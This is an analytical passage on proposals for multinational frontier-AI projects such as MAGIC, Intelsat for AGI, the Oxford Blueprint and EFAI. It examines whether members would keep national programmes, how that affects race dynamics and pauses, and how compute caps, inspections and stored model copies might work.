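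Duplicates probably deter exclusion least when a government wants to punish an enemy or slow its army, because it isn't seeking a concession. The EU disconnected the Russian banks a week after the invasion of Ukraine, and it would still have had a reason to do so if a duplicate had halved the damage.

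## What proposals for a joint AI project say about members' own programmes

Nobody has yet built a joint AI project that trains frontier models, so the rules for its members' own work exist only in proposals. Some would ban such work worldwide, and others would not limit it at all. The terms mostly depend on the problem a proposal is meant to address. Proposals meant to prevent a race to build dangerous AI would make the joint project the only one, while those meant to reduce dependence on the United States and China are mainly intended to add another competitor, so there is less reason to stop members from building more.

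### A monopoly on advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest terms. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people can do. The consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Its members would ban all other training runs above a computing limit and order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their top speed, would reach it in about a month, so the ban would also cover many models well behind the most advanced ones.

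Members would give up building general systems but could still build narrow ones for particular tasks. In return, they would share in the consortium's results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries.

A member that left the project would take little with it. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries, and to bar departing scientists from similar work. Britain built its bomb partly on what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos, and these rules would make it harder for a departing member to do the same. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, also makes the consortium responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

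Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to their proposal. They accept that the limit on calculations would have to fall over time as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. They also mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as an alternative to a single site. Governments might find that easier to accept, since they could bring their national labs into the consortium instead of closing them.

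Two later proposals put the ban first and the joint project afterwards. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would restrict frontier development until it was no longer catastrophically dangerous. A globally monitored project might be one condition for lifting the restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that everyone outside the project would stay restricted after it began. It also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one member, which would give members a reason to want protection from it.

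### Permission for the largest models

The philosopher Will MacAskill would give members more freedom. His proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after the satellite organisation whose members could build separate systems once they had consulted it. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen.

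MacAskill writes in his summary that members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty is looser. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and could check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. He singles out this ability because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development faster than anyone could control. Members would need no permission below the limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach it, so most national programmes could continue.

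The voting rules make these limits much weaker for the United States than for anyone else. It would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for certain major decisions, but not for approving a member's training run, so the United States could approve its own large models and refuse everyone else's. Enforcing the treaty does require two-thirds, so the other members, with 48% between them, could not act against the United States if it broke the rules.

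The American share of the votes could grow, because companies may buy part of the project but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% set aside for later investors, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and could make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

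MacAskill thinks the United States might try to take over the project once it had built AGI, so he adds two physical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would protect the project's own models but would not restrict an American programme in other data centres. They also would not give the other founders much to fall back on, since one part of the encrypted weights is useless on its own.

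MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join at all. He also lists threats that other countries could use to get it to negotiate. They could refuse to supply chips or chip-making machines, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after Boeing's European competitor. They might then threaten to race ahead with fewer precautions, or to sell the weights to China. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

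The prospect of Galileo gave Europe a milder form of this leverage over GPS, and Europe kept Galileo after the 2004 agreement. But the builders of an "Airbus for AGI" would need American approval to keep training their largest models once they had signed, so some of them might prefer to keep their rival project rather than sign.

Non-members would also have reasons to respect the limit. Those that never exceeded it without permission and did not attack members would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits. Those that did either would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as H100s or better. Read strictly, this would leave non-members short of chips even for models below the limit. MacAskill says his proposal is almost certainly wrong in its details.

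### A partnership that is itself a hedge

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with AI researchers, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would be a duplicate system with several owners, like Galileo, meant to protect them from a cut-off or unfavourable terms.

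The *Blueprint* compares this plan with three others, adapting a table from an earlier proposal called "An Airbus for AI":

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Protects independence? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Yes, but months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Low at first |
| Use open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Low |
| Support national companies | No | Partly, and may need foreign owners | High, because countries duplicate each other's infrastructure |
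| Join a multinational partnership | Yes, if members pool enough | Yes | Shared |

The partnership rates best partly because the *Blueprint* judges it by what it might achieve and the others by what they have achieved so far. The table also rates open models harshly. Elsewhere the *Blueprint* mentions a lag of only three months for some abilities, and Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months. The comparison treats the strategies as alternatives, although a government can follow several at once.

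The argument for pooling is based on cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They assume that costs will keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and warn that the underlying estimates are unreliable. They also cite a forecast that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 H100s, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined.

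The partnership would still depend on the United States for hardware. The *Blueprint* acknowledges in two notes that sufficient computing power in practice means American GPUs, and that the plans for European data centres assume continued access to them. The partnership would therefore be as exposed to a chip ban as a national programme. The *Blueprint* counted on five very large data centres, or "gigafactories", by 2027, but the EU was only inviting bids in July 2026, by then for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

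Abecassis and colleagues say very little about what members may build for themselves. In their main text, they set no limit on members' frontier work and refer to "preserving core members' strategic autonomy". They seem to expect economic incentives to limit that work instead. If the partnership paid to train a general model, national companies could concentrate on adapting it for customers.

The *Blueprint* leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them. That choice would affect how much a member could keep after leaving. A government that held the weights under a licence would still be technically able to run the model, while one that used a central service would lose access at once.

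### Laboratories that leave national work alone

Under a proposal in the Taipei Times (2025), also called "Airbus for AI", an international lab funded by governments and companies would do the expensive first stage of training and release the resulting models for free. National labs, universities and companies would then build on them, so members' own work would be part of the plan. Anyone who left the project could keep the latest model.

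The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a joint project modelled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members have always run their own physics institutes as well. The think tank wants the member countries, initially the EU and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, to keep control. It would prefer to set the project up as an EU Joint Undertaking, the kind of body that managed Galileo in its early years. A Joint Undertaking carries out research programmes and cannot forbid national ones.

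The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing to a joint project that governments have agreed on. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The lab is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

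The EFAI announcement places no limits on what the founders do elsewhere, and says that Europe must also "continue to support its existing companies and startups". EFAI is meant for research that is too long-term for investors and too expensive for universities. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its planners were considering AI agents, robotics and models that simulate the physical world.

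EFAI is also small. Governments plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,400 chips running constantly. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips. If EFAI's chips were as fast as H100s, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in five years, which is below the level at which MacAskill's treaty would require permission for a single model.

| Proposal | Limits on members' own work | What a member would keep if it left |
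|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Results already shared |
| Intelsat for AGI | Permission and checks above 10²⁷ operations | Part of the encrypted weights, useless alone |
| Oxford *Blueprint* | None in the main text | Depends on how the founders share the models |
| Airbus for AI | None | Copies of the published models |
| EFAI | None announced | Openly published research |

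### What EFAI's founders are funding separately

Germany helped found EFAI while paying for a frontier programme of its own. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) describes Next Frontier AI, a competition run by SPRIND, the German agency for breakthrough innovation. Germany provides the money, but teams from elsewhere in Europe can take part. In *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND promises to fund up to ten teams and plans to choose up to three winners in autumn 2028. It would then help each winner raise up to €1 billion, about as much as EFAI has to start with.

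The European Commission supports EFAI and also has its own competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which it opened in February 2026 to fund one large model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The consortium plans an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

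By a rough calculation, Domyn's model falls between the limits in MAGIC and MacAskill's treaty. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. A common rule of thumb is 20 fragments per parameter, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 20 times MAGIC's limit, but only 2% of what MacAskill would let members use without asking. The model would need less computing power if only some of its parameters were active at a time, though probably still more than MAGIC allows.

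In the week the joint lab launched, eight companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, also pledged to speed up their work on AI, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

European governments therefore keep separate programmes when a joint one allows it. This is weaker evidence of what members of a project like MAGIC would do, because none of these governments had promised to end its own programmes. Several of the programmes also began before EFAI and may end without being renewed. Britain's wartime plans for its own atomic research are a closer comparison, but the agreements of the time did not forbid them.

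### Reasons to expect parallel programmes

Military use is probably the strongest reason to expect members to keep some AI programme of their own under a treaty with real limits. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes an American-led project for allies and stresses that frontier AI has far greater security implications than CERN's research. Partners may disagree about a war, or about whether a joint model should choose targets. A government that expected to lose such an argument would want a model that its partners could not withhold. Unlike Intelsat's, MacAskill's draft treaty has no exemption for national security, and adding one would let members continue the work their neighbours fear most.

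If the United States signed a treaty to join a shared project, it would still have several private companies with frontier models, thousands of trained staff and investors who expect a return. The project MacAskill proposes would hire at least one of these companies, which would then know more about the joint models than most of the governments that owned the models. Smaller countries would have to decide what would happen to companies they had spent years subsidising.

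A government can hide a programme by running it in its own data centre, out of sight of the cloud companies that are supposed to report large jobs. A cluster of a thousand chips is much easier to hide than one of 100,000, so MAGIC's lower limit would be harder to enforce than MacAskill's. The project would also keep secrets from its members, and Britain's experience in the atomic bomb project suggests that a partner allowed to see only part of the work will plan for its own exclusion.

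Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment note in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that Anthropic had extended access to its most advanced model to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the American order of June 2026 cut them off. Governments that remember this may also doubt a promise of access from a project in which the United States has most of the votes.

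Winter-Levy's scenarios suggest that this doubt will matter more if AI advances quickly and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States will then have both the means and the motive to restrict access. If the gap stays small, governments can use open models and have less need for a programme of their own. Winter-Levy thinks that controlling something the leading countries need, such as a step in making chips, would help a country in almost every future. A country with such control might feel safe in a joint project without a national model.

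### Reasons to expect few at the frontier

Cost discourages members from duplicating a joint project. If ten countries shared the $20.6 billion cluster that the *Blueprint* projects for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion. A country that also built its own would pay eleven times as much in total. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any bridge power could sustain such spending alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also finds that no middle power can match the United States or China individually, and the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* reaches the same conclusion about any single European actor. The *Blueprint* and *CERN for AI* both advocate joint projects, but the gap in computing capacity supports their assessments.

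Chips and staff are scarce even for governments with money. The joint project cannot use chips that are committed to a national programme, and the supplier can refuse to sell more. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about staff, because 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies long ago. A joint project good enough to bring them back would probably also attract the best people from its members' national labs.

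These reasons apply mainly to programmes at the frontier. By the *Blueprint*'s figures, the leading training run of 2025 cost less than a tenth of what the leading run of 2028 will cost, so a government that accepted a model three years old could have one fairly cheaply. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends roughly this approach, in which a country keeps some capability of its own below the frontier and buys the best models from several suppliers. Leicht's *The Moonshot* warns that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would have to withstand American coercion and opposition from voters at home. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht nonetheless favours middle powers building frontier models together.

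Most members of a joint project would therefore probably keep modest programmes for defence, public services and their own languages, and very few would pay for a frontier effort of their own. The United States would be an exception, as would China if it joined, because both already have companies that can train leading models without the project's help.

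## Whether parallel national programmes would undo the project's restraint

Most members would probably keep modest national programmes alongside a joint project with a far larger budget. Their small size doesn't show that they are harmless, because such a project can restrain its members in at least three ways, and a national programme affects each kind of restraint differently.

### Three kinds of restraint

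Members may decide not to race because the project is already ahead. A government that expects to lose has little reason to spend billions trying. A national programme weakens this restraint only if it gets close enough to have a real chance of winning.

Owning part of the project may also deter members from attacking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses sabotage and pre-emptive attacks on rival AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder running from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. A member with good models of its own would lose less if an attack destroyed the project's models. That member might also become a target if its partners suspected it of secretly trying to reach the frontier.

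Finally, if its lead is long enough, the project can restrain itself by stopping training to study the risks of its latest model, without another developer overtaking it. MacAskill, in his proposal for Forethought, gives this as a main reason for a monopoly and says that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The ability to pause is probably the easiest of the three to lose, because one fast competitor is enough to end it.

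### What a member gives up by leaving

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a member's stake in the project is worth 100 to it, and its fallback value, what it would still have outside the project, is 10. The member would lose 90 by leaving. If it builds a national programme that raises its fallback value to 60, it would lose only 40. The member would lose the same amounts if an attack destroyed the project.

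A national fallback reduces what a member loses by leaving. This matters if the member has something to gain outside, such as the freedom to race or to use AI in a war its partners oppose. Suppose membership is worth 100 and that freedom is worth 50. With a fallback worth 10, the member stays, because it would lose 90 to gain 50. With a fallback worth 60, it leaves, because it would lose only 40.

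The same gap is the most a dominant member can extract by threatening expulsion, as with the payment services in Clayton and colleagues' model. The dominant member can demand money, votes or support in an unrelated dispute worth up to 90 from a member with a fallback of 10, but only up to 40 from one with a fallback of 60. A larger fallback therefore makes joining safer.

Whether a country may keep its own programme can also decide whether it joins at all. Suppose a country's programme is worth 60, and closing it to join would leave a fallback worth 10. Joining is worth 100 if nobody ever threatens the country and 10 if the dominant member extracts everything it can. If the country puts the chance of full extraction at 50%, joining is worth 55 on average, so it should stay out. Joining is the better choice only if that chance is below about 44%. If the country could keep its programme, joining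 would be worth at least 60, as much as staying out.

A ban on national programmes would thus bind members more firmly but might keep some countries from joining. The example leaves out competition for chips and staff, which would probably make everybody's stake less valuable if members kept their own programmes.

### How long the project could pause

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the nearest national programme is 12 months behind the project. The project would lose its lead if it paused for longer than that. If staff move back and forth and take the project's methods home, the lag might shrink to 3 months, and any pause longer than 3 months would then lose the lead.

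A member's programme shortens the pause only if it is closer to catching up than every rival outside the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China is about seven months behind the United States. If China stayed outside and kept training, an American-led project could pause for about seven months. A member's programme 12 months behind would not change that, but one three months behind would cut the pause to three months.

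The lag is only a rough guide to how long a follower needs to catch up, because followers learn from the leader and have less to learn once the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the catch-up time as

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the capability gap when the leader stops, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. A follower that had been keeping pace entirely through its own research catches up in exactly its lag. If 80% of its progress came from the leader, it needs about twice as long, so a lag of 3 months would allow a pause of 6.

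National labs in a joint project might well depend on it that heavily. But researchers who return from the project can also do original work at those labs, which raises *a* and brings the catch-up time back towards the plain lag. The project could slow the labs down by sharing less, but this would make members more afraid of exclusion.

The formula assumes the follower's research speed is constant. In Gan's fuller model, computing power doubles every six months and better AI models speed up research. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just stopped. If both sides pause and the follower secretly restarts after a year, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more chips. If it restarts after two years, it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two sides' AI models hasn't changed, so a project that watched only the gap would overestimate how much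 time it had.

This suggests that any pause should bind the national programmes too. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and to 27% if both do, so binding the follower adds little at that length. Binding the follower matters much more for a 24-month pause, because the leader cannot stop that long alone without losing its lead. A joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%.

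These percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing very advanced AI ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

### What the models of technology races assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that can be used to study how the number of programmes affects risk. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking less care. If the winner chose a safety level of s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

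Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster for n teams is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table applies this and the corresponding formula for teams that all know each other's capabilities, with μ set to 1.

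| Teams | Enmity | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. A joint project that allows national programmes would not reduce the number of teams, but it may still reduce enmity, since members share the benefits if the project wins. In their model, when teams know one another's capabilities, halving enmity among five teams reduces the risk about as much as cutting the number of teams from five to two. This comparison overstates the project's benefit, because the model assigns every team the same level of enmity, and joint ownership would not make an outside rival friendlier.

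The model also exaggerates the danger from small programmes because it draws every team's capability from the same range. Its version with public capabilities is more useful here. In that version, the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the best two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A national programme that ranks third, behind the project and an outside rival, therefore adds no risk.

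*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), looks at two states whose knowledge grows over time. Each can use a dangerous technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the competition but is also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

The lagging state's behaviour depends on how capable and how hostile it is. It waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile, but cuts corners on safety if it is capable and very hostile. In the second case, the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might. By this reasoning, a friendly member's programme would be fairly safe even if it were technically advanced. Expelling that member could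 make the programme dangerous, because the member would keep its capability and have a new grievance.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one example, both states deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and neither does if it is above about 20%. A project that shared partial safety fixes with its members' labs might therefore encourage them to deploy models they would otherwise have kept back.

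Several later models also have only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states that choose between racing and pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may take part in the real race. Such models can't easily represent a country that owns part of the project it is competing with, so they can only suggest how a member would behave.

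### The case against parallel programmes

Opponents can say that parallel programmes bring back the race the project was meant to end. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing companies that each gain from finishing early but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In the model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. Adding competitors makes each company race harder. When one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. If governments behaved similarly, a project that paused while its members' labs kept going would achieve much less than a rule that bound them all.

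Requiring national programmes to be safe would not solve this. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

Sharing the project's methods with weaker national labs could make matters worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies that bring competitors' capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners on safety, if safety measures greatly reduce performance. But keeping national labs well behind is also risky. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to what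 their opponents had just done. How people play a game is weak evidence of how governments would act, though the result agrees with what Stafford and colleagues predict for capable and hostile rivals.

A member with a good fallback could also threaten to leave unless the project relaxed its rules or ended a pause. The threat could work even if the member wanted to stay. Other members might then build up their own programmes in case it left, and each departure would make the project less valuable to the remaining members, as in the theory of coercion and fragmentation.

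### The case for them

Supporters of national programmes can reply that without them there may be no project, or one that a single member controls. Governments that fear exclusion will either refuse to join or build in secret. A secret programme is worse for restraint than an open one because nobody can account for it when planning a pause.

*The IAEA Solution*, another draft, by Stafford and Trager (2022), provides the best formal support. In its model, a leading state shares some of its older discoveries with a state that is behind, which in return does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, both race. The deal can hold because the shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Paying the weaker state to stay out doesn't work as well, because that state would fall so far behind that the leader would no longer have a reason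 to pay. The weaker state can foresee this, so it refuses the money.

The deal works only for some gaps between the two states. In one example, both states keep it when the weaker one is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one discovery, the weaker state prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager find such a middle range when the rewards for winning are high and the everyday benefits of AI are neither very small nor very large. They also show that the deal can survive imperfect monitoring.

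In this model, the weaker state runs no programme but keeps the ability to race. Any research it does breaks the deal, although Stafford and Trager say a real agreement could allow work in related fields. The model therefore supports giving members knowledge and trained people more clearly than letting them run frontier labs.

National programmes could also keep a project from collapsing if one member defected. If the United States took over the data centres on its territory, partners that had closed their own labs would have to accept whatever terms it offered. Partners that still had working models could continue together, and the United States might not attempt a takeover because it would gain less from one. Joint projects can also fail without anyone defecting, as Europe's joint rocket did in the early 1970s, and members would then need their own programmes to fall back on.

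The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a country can protect itself against exclusion with a less advanced model than it would need to race. A government that had to run its hospitals, tax office and air defences on a two-year-old model would be inconvenienced but hard to blackmail, and that model would do little to shorten the project's pause. But if AI improves so fast that a two-year-old model is nearly useless, for instance against an enemy with the latest one, only a programme near the frontier would be worth much as a fallback. That programme would also shorten the pause.

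### Compute caps with inspection

A limit on the size of training runs would allow members small national programmes but prevent large ones. To enforce it, inspectors would have to monitor known data centres, track new chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that monitoring and tracking would stay feasible if the limit were lowered, partly because so few companies make advanced chips, but that finding hidden chips would become impractical.

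Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about eight years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations, but three days to reach the MAGIC proposal's limit of 10²⁴.

A government could cut the eight years to about ten months by linking ten hidden sites, if the sites could work together without losing speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those are small models, but the methods are improving quickly.

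Public information is not enough to find every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and members of a joint project would presumably have to declare their chips, so inspectors should locate a larger share. They would still need a way to tell whether a declaration was complete.

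Ansari rates how close the various methods of verification are to use:

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now |
| Checking cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
| Telling AI training from other work by power use and network traffic | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Confirming a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
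| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research and development |
| Proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several governments' keys to start a training run | Speculative |

In 2026 inspectors could visit declared sites, compare power use with usage records, and notice a very large undeclared site, but they could not get a trustworthy count of operations from the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop counters that could provide one, and another four years to get them into wide use. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

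A cap on operations also becomes less effective as algorithms and data improve, even if everybody obeys it. Ansari lists other ways around a cap, including improving an existing model with a little extra training, and distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Members of a joint project could use its best model for this, so their national programmes might advance quickly without a large training run.

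Inspections can deter cheating even if they are not certain to catch it. In Gan's example of an agreement between two countries, a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the stronger one, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's assumed cost. The payoffs behind these figures are invented, but the example illustrates why inspection gets harder as national programmes approach the project's computing power.

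Inspection could also make the race riskier. In Armstrong and colleagues' table of results, risk is higher in every row when capabilities are public, because two teams that learn they are close take less care. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that learning about a rival can either calm a race or intensify it. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a member had kept to the limit.

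### Limiting national work to applications

Members could instead agree to build only on the project's models, for example by adapting them to a language, a health service or an army. Companies and ministries would get most of what they need, and national labs would have no reason to repeat the project's most expensive work.

Applications are hard to tell from frontier research. A team that teaches a model to write military software may also improve its ability to do AI research, which is what MacAskill most wants to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does not say where the line should be. It notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could watch the chips and the experts. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would leave fewer people to watch.

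In 2026 inspectors could check staff lists, interview researchers and look at how a lab used its chips. Methods that distinguish AI training from other computing by power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy in tests, but they don't show whether the training is permitted. For small projects, the rule would depend largely on members' honesty. Military labs would be the hardest to inspect, and they are also the labs governments are most likely to want to keep.

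### Guaranteed access

A guarantee of access to the project's models would reduce members' fear of exclusion without giving them programmes of their own that they could use to race. Members could verify that they had access by using the service. But they might not notice if the operator gave them a slightly weaker model than it used itself, so they would need to run the same tests on both models.

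Detecting a broken promise does not restore the service, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would let a founder stop others from misusing the project, but would not keep the models running for a founder that had lost access. If any founder could use the switches alone, one government could also shut down a service that all the others depended on.

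A required notice period would give members time to prepare. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months for a country that withdraws from limits on AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months would not be enough to also assemble a team and train a replacement for the project's best model, so a member would still need an existing programme or a copy of the model.

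### Copies held for members

The project could store a copy of its latest model for each member and release it only if the others cut that member off without cause. In the first example, unfair expulsion would then hurt a member less than leaving by choice. Suppose the copy raises a member's fallback from 10 to 60. A member expelled unfairly would lose only 40, so nobody could extract more than that by threatening expulsion. A member that left by choice would still lose 90, because it would not get the copy.

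It would be hard to write this rule so that governments couldn't abuse it. A dominant member could slow the service or withhold new features without formally expelling anyone, and a member that wanted to leave could provoke its own expulsion. Someone independent would have to decide quickly which had happened, and nobody could undo the release if that decision was wrong.

MacAskill's plan would split the encrypted weights among the nine founders and require two-thirds of them to open the model. If the United States took over the project, six of the other eight could still open and run the model, provided that they had kept the encrypted file and had enough chips. The plan would not protect a single founder that the rest excluded.

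In 2026, inspectors could check a stored copy by opening it at a guarded site, comparing its outputs with the working model's, and then resealing it. They could not be sure that the operator had no unencrypted copy, because a model has to be decrypted on the chips that run it. Some chips have protected areas meant to hide data even from their owner, but Ansari reports that these do not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which the largest models require.

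Stored copies also lose value as the project advances, so members would want frequent updates. In Gan's model of competing companies, if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Frequent updates might similarly give members less reason to race one another. But they would also give a member that obtained its copy a nearly current model to build on. Each storage site would be another place from which an outside rival could steal the model.
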